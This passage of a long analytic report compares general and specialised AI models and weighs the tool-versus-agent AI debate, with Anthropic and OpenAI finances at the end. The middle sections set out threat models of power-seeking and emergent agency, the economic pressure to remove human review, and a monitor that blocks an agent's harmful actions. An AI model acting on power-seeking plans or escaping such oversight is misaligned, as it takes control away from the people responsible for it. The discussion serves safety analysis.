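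Specialised models can beat larger general ones. *FEVO* (2025) reports that a finance model with 32 billion parameters outperformed two much larger general models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, on most financial tests. *Agentar-Fin-R1* (2025) claims a similar advantage for another model of that size, which also kept its general skills and scored 93.8 per cent on a mathematics test. In both cases the developers tested their own model, and the general models used for comparison are now far behind the best.

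*InvestPhilBench* (2026) is less favourable to specialisation. It concludes that financial training helps a lot with simple tasks such as classification but doesn't close the gap with leading general models on complex reasoning. However, its trial compared those models with smaller finance models, so size may again explain much of the difference.

### Programming contests

OpenAI came closer to testing Sutton's argument. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares three of the company's systems. The first, o1, is a general model that reasons at length before it answers. The second, o1-ioi, is a version of o1 prepared for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. The third, o3, is o1's general-purpose successor.

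OpenAI gave o1-ioi extra reinforcement learning on programming problems and an elaborate, hand-designed strategy for the contest. The system split each problem into its separately marked parts and generated 10,000 candidate programs for each part. The model then wrote test inputs, and the system grouped programs that gave identical outputs. It ranked the groups using weights OpenAI had tuned on earlier olympiads, then submitted up to 50 programs per problem, starting with the hardest parts.

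In the live contest, o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600, about the middle of the field. Random selection from the same candidates would have scored about 156, so its selection strategy added nearly 60 points. OpenAI later gave o3 the same problems and limit of 50 submissions. o3 generated about 1,000 programs for each whole problem, and the 50 that had taken the most computation were submitted. With this crude rule, o3 scored 395.64 points, above the gold-medal threshold of roughly 360.

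The gap was similar on Codeforces, a website that rates programmers by their results in contests. The rating rose from 1,673 for o1 to 1,807 with the extra training and 2,214 with the full strategy. An early version of o3 reached 2,724 without that strategy. During training, o3 had learned its own checking method. For hard problems, it often wrote a second program that was slow but simple, and compared the two programs' answers.

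This follows Sutton's pattern on a small scale, in that the hand-made strategy helped at first and a model with more training then made it unnecessary. It is weaker evidence about whether breadth helps, because both systems were built on general language models, and o3 had more reinforcement learning and, for the olympiad, newer training data. The paper doesn't compare a model trained on a broad range of data with one trained only on code.

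In 2026 a specialised system took the lead again. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned NVIDIA's general model Nemotron-3-Ultra on contest solutions written by GLM-5.2, another general model. In each round of work during IOI 2026, their system generated at least 200 programs per problem, submitted ten varied ones and used the scores to guide the next round. It earned 535.4 points out of 600, while the best human contestant earned 498.27. The system did not compete on equal terms with the human contestants, because the team ran it without supervision from the organisers and used up to 760 of NVIDIA's GB300 chips.

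This result complicates the view that general models outperform specialised ones, but doesn't reverse it. GLM-5.2 wrote the training solutions, and it still did better than the specialised model on the previous year's problems when each had one attempt (66 per cent of the marks against 59). In the standard version of the system, the rounds of submission and correction raised the score on those problems from 304 points to 502. Most of that procedure is search with feedback, and Sutton counts search as a general method. The team also added a special selection procedure for the final round of the live contest, but it made little measurable difference. Five later runs without the contest-specific changes averaged 521.72 points and ranged from 495 to 545.8.

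The same experiments provide good evidence that small models can do well on narrow tasks. Ficek and colleagues also trained a much smaller Nemotron model, which uses 3 billion parameters at a time, compared with 55 billion for the large one. Contest training raised its score on IOI 2025 with one attempt from 21.7 to 48.5 per cent of the marks, slightly more than the large model earned without such training. With the rounds of correction, it reached 468 points, enough for a gold medal. An agent that does only one repetitive task, trying something and reading the result, may therefore need only a small model. But nearly all of the improvement came from imitating solutions by a larger general model. Reinforcement learning alone raised the small model's score only to 24.9 per cent.

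### From AlphaProof to Gemini

Google DeepMind has tried both general and specialised systems on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest in which the world's best school students try to solve six problems. In 2024 it used two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) explains how they worked.

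AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. Few people write mathematics in Lean, so DeepMind used a version of Gemini, its general model, to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. AlphaProof then searched for proofs and trained on those that passed the check to prepare for harder problems, using the reinforcement learning method DeepMind had developed for chess and Go. AlphaGeometry 2 combined a language model with a program that derives geometric facts by fixed rules.

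AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together solved four of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, scoring 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. Experts first had to translate the problems into formal language. Some solutions took up to three days, while human contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours.

A year later DeepMind entered a version of Gemini instead. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, report that it scored 35 points. It read the problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, within the human time limit. An OpenAI model got the same score on the same five problems, according to Willison (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*.

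The winning Gemini was a general model, but DeepMind had given it extra training on theorem-proving, a collection of good solutions to other problems, and some hints about how to approach the olympiad. Still, another advanced version of Gemini entered a programming contest two months later, which AlphaProof couldn't have done. Breuer (2025), in *Gemini achieved gold-medal performance at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*, reports that this version reached gold-medal level and solved a problem that no university team could.

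The order of events is what one would expect if technical results drove the change. DeepMind tried a Gemini-based system on the 2024 problems, found the results promising, and switched to Gemini the following year. But Google was developing Gemini anyway, for reasons that had little to do with olympiads, so the contest can explain only why DeepMind used a general model for mathematics. DeepMind also said it would keep working on AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry, since a computer-checked proof has obvious advantages over one that merely looks right.

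Chen (2026) reported in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that a model from the Chinese social network RedNote achieved a perfect score in July 2026. HotNews.ro's *Premieră* (2026), which carries an AFP report, adds that Huawei announced a perfect score too, and that only seven of the 666 human contestants achieved one. An American investor also claimed 42 out of 42 for models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot and Axiom Math. Jurnalul.ro's *Premieră mondială* (2026) reports that the olympiad's organisers marked only the RedNote and Huawei entries, while AI agents marked the other four. A perfect score doesn't show how much of a model's training was aimed at olympiad problems, so these results are better evidence that models have improved than that general models beat specialised ones.

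### The unit distance conjecture

OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its models had settled a question that, unlike olympiad problems, had no known solution. The question is how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when *n* points are placed on a flat surface. Paul Erdős posed it in 1946 and conjectured that the largest possible number grows only slightly faster than *n*, as *n*^(1 + ε) with an ε that shrinks towards zero as *n* increases. The best arrangement anyone knew was a kind of square grid, which is consistent with his conjecture.

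The model disproved the conjecture by showing that for infinitely many values of *n* there are arrangements with at least *n*^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin has since shown that δ can be 0.014. Even a δ this small refutes the conjecture, because it does not shrink as *n* grows. The construction uses algebraic number theory, which few people expected to matter for a question about points on a plane.

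OpenAI says this was a new general-purpose reasoning model, which it had not trained specifically for mathematics or given a procedure for searching through proof strategies. If so, the proof is the strongest single result in favour of general models, because the model had none of the help that Gemini got in 2025. Outside mathematicians checked the proof, but nobody outside OpenAI can check how the model was trained. OpenAI also tried the model on a collection of Erdős problems, and one success doesn't establish how often it would do better than a specialised system. The surprising connection was between two fields of mathematics, so a model trained only on mathematics might have found it too.

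### Where transfer fails

The comparisons in finance, code and mathematics all involve language models, and most of those models differ in size, training and budget as well as breadth. DeepMind's Gato, from 2022, allows a cleaner comparison. Reed and colleagues trained one network with 1.2 billion parameters on 604 tasks, including playing Atari games, captioning images, holding conversations and stacking blocks with a robot arm. They converted words, pieces of images, button presses and joint movements into tokens, and the network learned to predict the next token of text or action.

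On more than 450 of the tasks, Gato got at least halfway from random play to the level of the expert programs that had produced its training data. But its breadth greatly reduced its performance on Atari games. When Reed and colleagues trained a network of the same design and size on Atari alone, it beat the average human on 44 games, while Gato did so on 23. They had kept Gato small so that it could control a robot in real time, and they expected a larger version to do better.

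*A Generalist Agent* also reports a direct test of transfer. The researchers withheld four tasks, trained smaller versions of Gato on different selections of the remaining data, and then gave each version a limited number of demonstrations of a withheld task.

| Withheld task | Effect of training on all the other data | Effect of training on text and images only |
|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | Best result | No benefit |
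| Assembling an object with a simulated robot | Best result, by a small margin | Harmful |
| Collecting apples in a 3D world | No better than training on similar tasks | Helpful |
| Atari boxing | No benefit | No benefit |

Pretraining on text and images did not help, and sometimes hurt, on the pole and simulated robot tasks, which involve numbers such as positions and speeds. It did help on the apple task, probably because the pictures there look fairly natural. Boxing looks like nothing else in the data, and a network trained from scratch seemed to do better on it than all the pretrained ones. Training on closely related tasks could be extremely valuable, however. Gato had already seen thousands of examples of a robot stacking red blocks on blue ones. After 500 demonstrations of stacking a blue block on a green one, it succeeded 60 per cent of the time, compared with 0.5 per cent for a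 network without the earlier training.

Gato is a small, old model, and larger ones may transfer learning between tasks where it did not. But its results suggest that transfer depends on how similar the tasks are, so training on web data may do little to help a model forecast the weather.

### Weather, proteins and chess

A snapshot of the atmosphere in GraphCast contains about 235 million numbers. If a language model used one token for each number, a model that could handle a million tokens at once would take in less than half a per cent of the snapshot. It would then have to write out another 235 million numbers as its forecast. Developers could convert the weather into tokens more efficiently, as Gato's designers did with joint movements, and train one network on weather and text together. But including the text would be worthwhile only if it improved the forecast, and the cart-pole result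 gives little reason to expect that.

Proteins look more promising for a language model, because their sequences are strings of letters. Yet as of May 2026 no agentic system could predict a protein's folded structure without AlphaFold's help, according to the news article *Google I/O showed how the path for AI-driven science is shifting*. This is a journalist's assessment, not a test result. The hurricane comparisons of 2025 and 2026 tested AI weather models against physics-based models and human forecasters, but included no language model. The case for specialisation in these two fields therefore rests on the lack of a general competitor, which is weaker evidence than a direct comparison that a general model lost.

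Chess is a different kind of exception. A specialised engine such as Stockfish examines millions of positions a second and scores them with a small network trained only on chess. A language model that reasons in words can consider only a minute fraction of that number. Fast search under exact rules gives the engine its advantage, even over a general model that may well have read every chess book on the internet. An agent could run Stockfish, but the specialised tool would then be choosing the moves.

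### The pattern in the results

On the whole, general models do better where tasks share language, code and reasoning, and specialised models do better where the data are numerical and physical. The web has many proofs, programs and company reports, along with people's explanations of what is wrong with them, but very little that would help a model calculate the humidity at 37 levels of the atmosphere.

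In 2023, a small finance model with enough labelled examples beat GPT-4 by nine points at classifying headlines, which is a language task, so the division isn't simply between words and numbers. A specialised model does well when it has plenty of examples that closely match the job. General models have the advantage when such examples are scarce, when the job keeps changing, or when it takes many steps of reasoning.

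Most of the newest results fit this pattern. The perfect olympiad scores and the unit distance proof came from language models working on problems that people state and solve in words and symbols. The 2026 programming olympiad fits less well, because a model with specialised training beat every human contestant in a field where general models should be strong. But its developers started from one general model and used another to write the training solutions, much as finance companies now add their own data to an open general model. In these fields, almost all developers start with a general model and decide how much specialised training to add. They therefore have a sound technical reason to build broad models for language and code, but no comparable reason to stop building specialised weather models.

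## Whether systems that act outperform systems that advise

The success of general models with language, code and mathematics gives developers a reason to build broad systems, but not a reason to have them carry out tasks instead of telling people how to do them. The unit distance proof, for example, was a piece of writing that mathematicians read and checked. People who worried about the dangers of AI argued over this choice long before anyone could build a capable general system of either kind. An AI that only gives advice looked much safer, so it mattered a great deal whether it would also be good enough that developers wouldn't go on to build one that acts.

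### The tool AI proposal

In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for AI systems that advise rather than act. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012) reproduces the argument, which was part of his critique of the Singularity Institute, a small research group that studied the risks of advanced AI. He used Google Maps as his example. It scores many routes and shows the driver the best one, which the driver can reject and ask for another.

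Karnofsky described such a program as working in two steps. It first calculates which action would score highest on some measure, given its data. A tool then explains that action and its likely results to the user, while an agent carries it out. Programmers can nearly always separate the two steps, so they can have the program explain the action instead of carrying it out. Karnofsky thought people should expect AGI to work this way by default, because almost all existing software could.

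He had heard the objection that a system must act to gather data. He replied that a tool could treat its data as fixed and, if more would help, tell its users what to collect and why. People could later let it skip reviews that experience had shown to be unnecessary. People now configure coding agents in much the same way, and each skipped review makes the tool a little more like an agent.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, disagreed, arguing that software normally acts without consulting anyone. A computer rearranges its memory without the user's permission, a car adjusts its own fuel mixture, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. People notice the programs that make suggestions because they interact with those programs directly. In his view, a program should consult a person only if that person's judgment would help enough to justify the delay, and usually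 it would not.

Yudkowsky also doubted that people could properly judge the advice of a system that knew far more than they did. A chess program's full reason for a move is a tree of billions of possible continuations. A biologist who is told that a certain DNA sequence will produce a cancer-curing protein has to trust that the protein will fold as predicted. AlphaFold has since weakened this example, because biologists who can't follow its reasoning can still check its record in blind tests and its confidence score for each amino acid. No comparable record exists for advice on questions such as whether two companies should merge.

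Yudkowsky was mainly concerned with safety. He argued that a powerful adviser would need much of the same careful engineering as an agent, and he allowed that an adviser might be the better design. He did not claim that advisers would be less capable.

### The cost of waiting for people

Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), an essay its pseudonymous author has expanded several times, argues that systems that act (agents) will outperform systems that advise (tools). It claims that agents will be worth more because people are slow, and that they will also become more intelligent, though either claim could be true without the other.

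The economic argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If a process spends a fraction *h* of its time waiting for a person, then however fast the rest becomes,

maximum speed-up = 1 / *h*.

In Gwern's example, a person causes half the delay in a trading system, so speeding up the AI can at most double the system's speed. As the AI gets faster, the person accounts for more of the remaining time, so the gain from removing the person grows. At some point a firm may prefer an agent that makes slightly worse decisions far more quickly or cheaply.

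People may also stop improving the decisions. In "advanced chess", each player uses a computer. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly chose between moves that the program suggested, and this still helped them win. Within roughly a decade, human involvement had gone from an advantage to a handicap. From about 2007, according to Gwern, games were increasingly decided by human errors, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

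A more recent comparison comes from hurricane forecasting, where official forecasters consult Google's model before issuing their own forecasts. In 2026, the official forecasts were less accurate than the model's on storm tracks but not on intensity. Forecasters deliberately gave up some of that track accuracy to keep their forecasts consistent. Neither the model nor the forecasters order evacuations, so the comparison is evidence about the value of a human check and only indirectly about letting AI act.

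### A task of 200 steps

Suppose an AI has to reconcile a year's invoices, which takes 200 steps. If the AI needs ten seconds per step, its work takes 33 minutes. If a person then spends two minutes approving each step, approval adds 400 minutes, which is 92 per cent of the total. A faster AI would save at most 33 minutes, while removing the approvals would make the job 13 times as fast.

Suppose that an AI agent handles a 200-step invoice task alone, gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and can't correct its errors. Its chance of finishing without a mistake is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent, so it would be almost useless despite its speed.

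If the agent catches and repairs nine out of ten of its own mistakes, perhaps by checking that the totals agree, the rate of uncorrected errors falls from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent per step. The chance of finishing all 200 steps without an uncorrected error rises to 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82 per cent. A person who approves every step but misses one mistake in ten does no better, and spends 6.7 hours on the task.

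Another solution is to add checkpoints, where a person spends five minutes reviewing each block of 20 steps and sends faulty blocks back for the agent to redo. About 18 per cent of blocks contain a mistake, so the job needs about 12 reviews, including repeats, which take an hour in total. If the reviewer catches nine out of ten faulty blocks, the job has an 80 per cent chance of finishing without a mistake.

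| Arrangement | Human time | Chance of a clean finish |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves every step and catches 90% of mistakes | 6.7 hours | 82% |
| The agent works alone and corrects nothing | None | 13% |
| The agent works alone and corrects 90% of its mistakes | None | 82% |
| A person reviews every 20 steps and catches 90% of faulty blocks | 1 hour | 80% |
| The agent corrects 90% of its mistakes, and a person reviews every 20 steps | 50 minutes | 98% |

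These numbers are invented, and some of the assumptions are generous. If a reviewer needed 40 minutes to check 20 steps properly, checkpoints would save no time. The calculation also treats mistakes as independent, but an agent that has misunderstood its instructions will probably make the same mistake when it tries again. Some steps, such as payments, can't be undone, so a sensible firm would put a checkpoint before them even if that meant stopping more often.

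Still, in the best arrangement in the table, the AI chooses and carries out 20 steps between checks. This makes it an agent, even though a person stays in charge. The economic case for agents therefore doesn't depend on removing people altogether.

### How long agents can work alone

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the length of tasks that agents can complete. It estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, then gives the same tasks to agents. Most of the tasks involve software. An agent's "50 per cent time horizon" is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes in half of its attempts.

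METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the horizon at 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. METR later corrected its method, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent. By May 2026 it was reporting at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, though it regards measurements beyond 16 hours as unreliable because its tasks are too easy for such models.

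The trend seems to have accelerated. In his slides *A Safety Case for the Scientist AI* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio cited METR's finding that the time horizon had doubled every seven months, and perhaps every four months in 2024. He extrapolated to human-level planning within five years. *Time Horizon 1.1* gave a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, before the correction.

A long horizon at 50 per cent can still mean a short one at the reliability that a business needs. Suppose an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task. With a horizon of *H*, its chance of completing a task of length *t* is

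*P*(*t*) = 0.5^(*t*/*H*).

For *H* = 16 hours, the chance of success is at least 99 per cent only if the task takes a person 14 minutes or less. Real agents may not follow this curve, but it shows why a firm might let an agent work for hours and still want someone to check the result.

METR's measurements support Aguirre's view that developers first released general models as assistants mainly because the models couldn't be trusted to act. By 2026 that obstacle had largely disappeared for software work. But METR tests agents working alone and doesn't compare them with skilled people advised by the same model. Longer time horizons are therefore evidence that agents have become practical, but not that they produce better work than an expert with good advice.

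### Learning by choosing what to try

Gwern also claims that an AI becomes more capable if it can choose its own data, computations and experiments, even if its users only want answers.

Choosing each test in light of earlier results can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose a metal part cracks above some temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees, and an engineer wants to know that temperature to within one degree. If she tests parts at random temperatures, she will need a thousand or more tests. If she chooses each temperature after seeing the last result, she can halve the remaining range every time and finish after ten tests, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. For an error of *ε*, the number of tests falls from roughly 1/*ε* to roughly log(1/*ε*). Gwern cites this result but notes that it comes from a toy problem. Few real questions can be answered by tests that each rule out half of the remaining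 possibilities.

AlphaGo became about as good as a professional by using a network that learned to predict the moves in human games. It became superhuman by playing against itself, which let it explore positions that had never come up in those games. A robot arm that moves at random will almost never grip an object, so a recording of its movements contains hardly any successes to learn from. An agent controlling the arm can instead repeat a movement that nearly worked and vary it slightly.

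Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always choose to only answer questions. But this compares the best possible systems, and developers have to choose between the ones they can afford to build. The proof also assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when not to act. Gwern says that agents are harder to build and can need much more computing power to train.

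A bigger problem is that Gwern's essay defines actions very broadly. They include a robot's movements, but also which parts of its input a network focuses on and which examples a training program selects. AlphaFold 2 benefits from several such choices, including the selection of confident predictions for its training, yet it is still a tool, because biologists decide what to do with the structures it predicts. The essay's argument is a good reason to let a system make choices while it learns or calculates, but a much weaker reason to let the finished product send emails and spend money.

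GraphCast suggests another limit on the advantage of acting. It learned from a fixed record of past weather. An agent would have had little opportunity to choose its own data, because it could not create a hurricane as an experiment. Choosing what to try helps most where good data are scarce and each attempt takes little time or money.

Programming fits that description well. In Ficek and colleagues' contest experiments, a model scored much higher when it could submit its code and correct it over several rounds. Some of that gain may come from making more attempts, but a model that can run its code certainly has an advantage over one that can only write it. However, it needs only a test environment, and a person can still decide whether to install the finished program.

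### Three routes to agency

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives three reasons to expect agents. They may be more useful, available training methods may produce them more efficiently than other systems, or they may arise as a by-product of making systems more sophisticated. Carlsmith focuses on "agentic planning", in which a system uses a model of the world to make and execute plans that serve its objectives. By this definition, even a system that only answers questions can be an agent if it plans how to find the answer.

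Carlsmith puts the most weight on usefulness. Designing an experiment or selling a product at a profit means choosing actions by their likely consequences, often in unfamiliar situations with little room for trial and error. A system that couldn't do this would be useless for much of the work people want to automate.

He explains the argument from training methods with an analogy. If people want tables and the cheapest wood is flammable, carpenters have an incentive to make flammable tables, even though nobody wants tables to be flammable. Developers who lack data for most tasks may likewise find it cheapest to train one system that learns new tasks from a few examples. If the best way to get that system is to train a planner with a broad picture of the world, they will build planners even for jobs that don't need one.

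Agency as a by-product, which resembles the "emergent agency" that Chan and colleagues warn of, is the most disputed of the three. Even a network that only learns to predict text might develop internal planning. Gwern considered a similar worry mostly theoretical until he saw how well GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model trained only to predict text, could imitate an agent. Bengio argues in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that agents make up an exponentially small share of all possible predictors, so one is unlikely to appear by accident. But training doesn't pick a predictor at random, and it may favour planning if planning helps a network to predict.

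Developers deliberately train models to act, so an accident isn't needed to explain today's agents. The argument from training methods fits the history better, because once developers had general text predictors, turning one into an agent was much cheaper than building an agent from scratch.

Carlsmith qualifies the case for agents. He thinks people have often been wrong to predict that AI will need a certain ability for a task because humans use it. Self-driving cars, for instance, manage with little understanding of the wider world. He also shows how a company could automate its chief executive's planning without any single planner. One system would propose plans, another would predict their effect on earnings, a third would predict whether a panel of people would consider them legal and ethical, and a fourth would divide them into tasks. Together, the systems would act like an agent trying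 to raise earnings, though none of them would have that goal. The company could also give one of the four jobs to a person.

### More useful or necessary

Whether agents are necessary for people to get a benefit of AI, or only more useful than systems that advise, depends on the benefit. The two claims are easy to confuse.

Sometimes users want to be spared work. As Gwern says, people who ask for directions really want to be at their destination without having driven there. Even the best advice can't provide that, so systems that act are better at saving labour almost by definition.

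In other cases the user needs only knowledge, so advice is enough. A biologist who wants a protein's structure gains nothing if the model can also book a laboratory. Small specialised models are still advancing here. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes a genomics model with 200 million parameters that outperformed one with 40 billion. This compares model sizes, not tools with agents, but it is evidence that scientific benefits don't always depend on the kind of system the largest developers invest in most.

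Many of the benefits that AI companies promise, such as cures for diseases, would take thousands of steps to achieve. People could carry out those steps with good advice, only more slowly. Three proposals are attempts to show how much people could achieve this way.

### Drexler's AI services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposes "comprehensive AI services", in which many systems would each perform a limited task and some would develop new systems whenever people needed a new service. Together, they could eventually do anything a general agent could. Drexler argues that people value the service itself, such as a translation or a spacecraft design, and that no single service needs every ability. Combining all the abilities in one agent would therefore make it harder to build and control, with no clear gain.

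His example is cancer research. Researchers would use separate systems to model cells, run experiments and compare proposals, instead of telling one agent to cure cancer. People would still decide which projects to fund and approve treatments for patients, as the law already requires.

Drexler expects AI to take over decisions where speed is critical, such as launching defensive missiles or trading shares, and the AI services he describes include agents with limited tasks. But he expects people to keep strategic decisions, which are less urgent and have higher stakes. A system that can make an excellent decision can also suggest excellent options, and choosing between them need not take long.

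The invoice task does not fit this division well, because its steps are neither urgent nor strategic. No single step matters much, but approving all of them takes most of a working day. Carlsmith expects that as AI systems become faster, people will increasingly slow them down, which will create pressure to automate completely. Drexler's approach, however, allows people to approve the overall plan and leave routine steps to the system. That saves most of the time, but it also means using an agent.

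Drexler's picture of many separate systems has held up only in part. He found it hard to imagine developers treating all of biomedical research as one task for a generic system to learn. For language and code, developers now start with one general model and adapt it. But an agent that uses AlphaFold when it needs a protein structure looks much like his network of services, with a general model as the coordinator.

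He also concedes that no clear line separates safe services from dangerous agents. He predicts that people will probably build general agents out of scientific curiosity and a long-standing wish to do so, even though commercial and military competition don't in themselves require them. If he is right, the research ideal explains the pursuit of general agents better than technical necessity does.

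### Bengio's Scientist AI

Bengio's alternative goes further, because its central AI would not act at all. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, on which he is lead author, describes a "Scientist AI" with two parts. One generates theories that could explain the data, and the other answers questions by using those theories to calculate how probable each answer is. Training would reward the system for accurate probabilities and never for changing the world.

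A predictor can have unintended effects on the world. For example, a published election forecast may change how people vote. The designers would therefore have the predictor answer as if it did not exist, so that it couldn't make its predictions come true.

The proposal includes an answer to Gwern's argument about experiments, which is that a system can work out which experiment would be most informative without having the goal of running it. Suppose two theories are equally likely, and one experiment would give the same result under both while another would give opposite results. A predictor can calculate from its own probabilities that only the second would show which theory is right, and recommend it for a person to carry out. This would keep much of the advantage of choosing what to try, but there would still be a delay while the person ran the experiment. That delay matters little if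 an experiment takes a month, but a great deal if a computer could run thousands in an hour.

Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit organisation in Montreal, to build such a system. According to Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025), it started with 15 researchers and nearly $30 million. The partnership that Microsoft announced with OpenAI in 2023 was worth more than 300 times as much. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (July 2026) announced a paper with a mathematical argument that such a predictor could be honest and have no goals of its own. The argument is about safety, and only a comparison of trained systems could show whether a Scientist AI would perform as well as the leading models.

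The design has also moved towards agents. In April 2026, Bengio told Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that he believed the same predictor could become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. Bengio is the leading advocate of non-agentic AI, yet he is working on an agent, presumably because he thinks advice alone won't satisfy everyone.

Critics whom Wiblin mentions doubt that the guarantees would hold in practice. They also point out that leading models are improving so fast, and cost so much to match, that Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter. One reply is that it need not replace those models. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* also proposes using it as a guardrail that estimates the probability that an agent's next action will cause harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high. A guardrail might not have to match the agent at everything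 it does. But this use assumes that other companies will build agents, so it supports the claim that agents can be made safer more than the claim that people can do without them.

### Aguirre's limit on combining abilities

Aguirre would stop short of full AGI, but he would allow AI to be autonomous, general or highly intelligent, and with care even to combine two of these. He calls such systems "Tool AI", a wider use of the term than Karnofsky's because it includes narrow systems that act on their own. He would accept both a self-driving car and a highly intelligent general adviser.

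He claims that such systems could provide almost everything people want from AI. He argues that physics already has physicists, and that medicine has millions of researchers who would make good use of better tools. His evidence includes AlphaFold, which needed little computation. He admits that cures for some diseases would take longer without AGI and calls this a real drawback. For people who are ill now, a delayed benefit may be little better than none.

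Aguirre also acknowledges that some narrow jobs need broad knowledge. Fairly small systems can drive reasonably well, for example, but driving reliably enough to be safe takes extensive understanding of the world. As a compromise, he suggests that a developer could use half its computing power for general training and half to make the model exceptionally good at a few things.

Aguirre's limit would be hard to enforce, because a very capable general adviser needs little added to become an agent. In 2012, people replying to Karnofsky's argument said that whoever could build a general tool could build a general agent, and that people would want one. AutoGPT later made the conversion with little code, though the result was crude. Aguirre concedes that greatly increasing any one of the three properties tends to increase the others. He suggests training models with a deliberately limited ability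 to plan, or advisers that avoid questions about what to do. Both would make the product less useful, so a developer who adopted them when competitors did not would risk losing customers.

For that reason he doesn't rely on developers' restraint. He wants governments to cap the computing power used for any model, and to hold developers strictly liable for harm from systems that combine all three properties, with exemptions for those that are weak, narrow or passive. He believes people can have most of the benefits without general agents, but he doesn't expect companies to stop building them unless the law changes what is profitable.

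## What customers buy and how one model serves many markets

By late 2026 businesses were buying general-purpose models at a rate of tens of billions of dollars a year, though the companies selling them were not yet making a steady profit. Much of that spending seems to have gone on help with writing software. Surveys of ordinary firms and workers found weaker demand.

### Revenue and how customers pay

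The best figures come from Anthropic, which had to disclose its finances when it applied in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. US rules require such an application to include audited annual accounts, but the figures for 2026 are unaudited (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also warns that the information is incomplete and may change.

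| Period | Anthropic's revenue | Operating profit or loss | Audited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $0.39 billion | −$2.98 billion | Yes |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | −$8.06 billion | Yes |
| January to March 2026 | $4.73 billion | −$1.67 billion | No |
| April to June 2026 | $11.56 billion | +$0.97 billion | No |
| July to September 2026 | $16.96 billion | −$0.57 billion | No |

Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* gives the annual figures, and Rijo gives the later quarterly figures. The first-quarter figure is the half-year total minus the second-quarter figure.

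Anthropic's revenue grew quarter on quarter by 144 per cent in the second quarter of 2026 and by 47 per cent in the third. Few companies of any size grow by 47 per cent in three months, though Nolan (2026) emphasises the slowdown in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Anthropic says it returned to an operating loss mainly because it rented $5 billion of computing on short commitments, which costs much more than booking capacity for several years, and recorded $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations.

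OpenAI's figures are less reliable because outsiders have to depend on press reports. The company filed its IPO application confidentially in June 2026, according to Wheatley's *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork* (2026). The Financial Times reported that OpenAI took in $13 billion in 2025 and spent $34 billion, according to Stan's *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (2026). By August 2026, its annualised revenue was more than $40 billion, roughly double the rate at the end of 2025, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Revenue Run Rate Tops $40 Billion as IPO Nears* (2026).

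An annual rate of this kind, usually called a run rate, is a projection from recent sales. Willison (2026) quotes a Reuters account of how Anthropic calculates it:

run rate = 13 × (usage-based sales in the last 28 days) + 12 × (monthly subscription sales).

A run rate projects a company's recent sales over a full year, so when sales are growing quickly, it is far above anything the company has yet earned in a year. The research firm Sacra estimates that Anthropic's run rate was about $80 billion at the end of October 2026, while its actual revenue over the twelve months to September was about $35 billion. The run rate is a good guide to the next year's revenue only if customers keep buying at October's pace. Many could cut their spending at any time, according to *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026), and five unnamed customers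 provided about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

Most of Anthropic's customers pay for what they use. In 2025 these usage-based sales came to about $3.8 billion, while subscriptions brought in $789 million, or 17 per cent of the total, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). OpenAI, by contrast, earned most of its revenue from ChatGPT subscriptions in late 2024, according to Silicon UK's *Anthropic 'Reaches $3bn' AI Revenue Rate, Spurred By Business*. By November 2026 most of its revenue came from businesses, its president Greg Brockman said in Reuters' *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027, now counts majority of sales* (2026). Not all of that business revenue is usage-based, since businesses also buy subscriptions for their staff.

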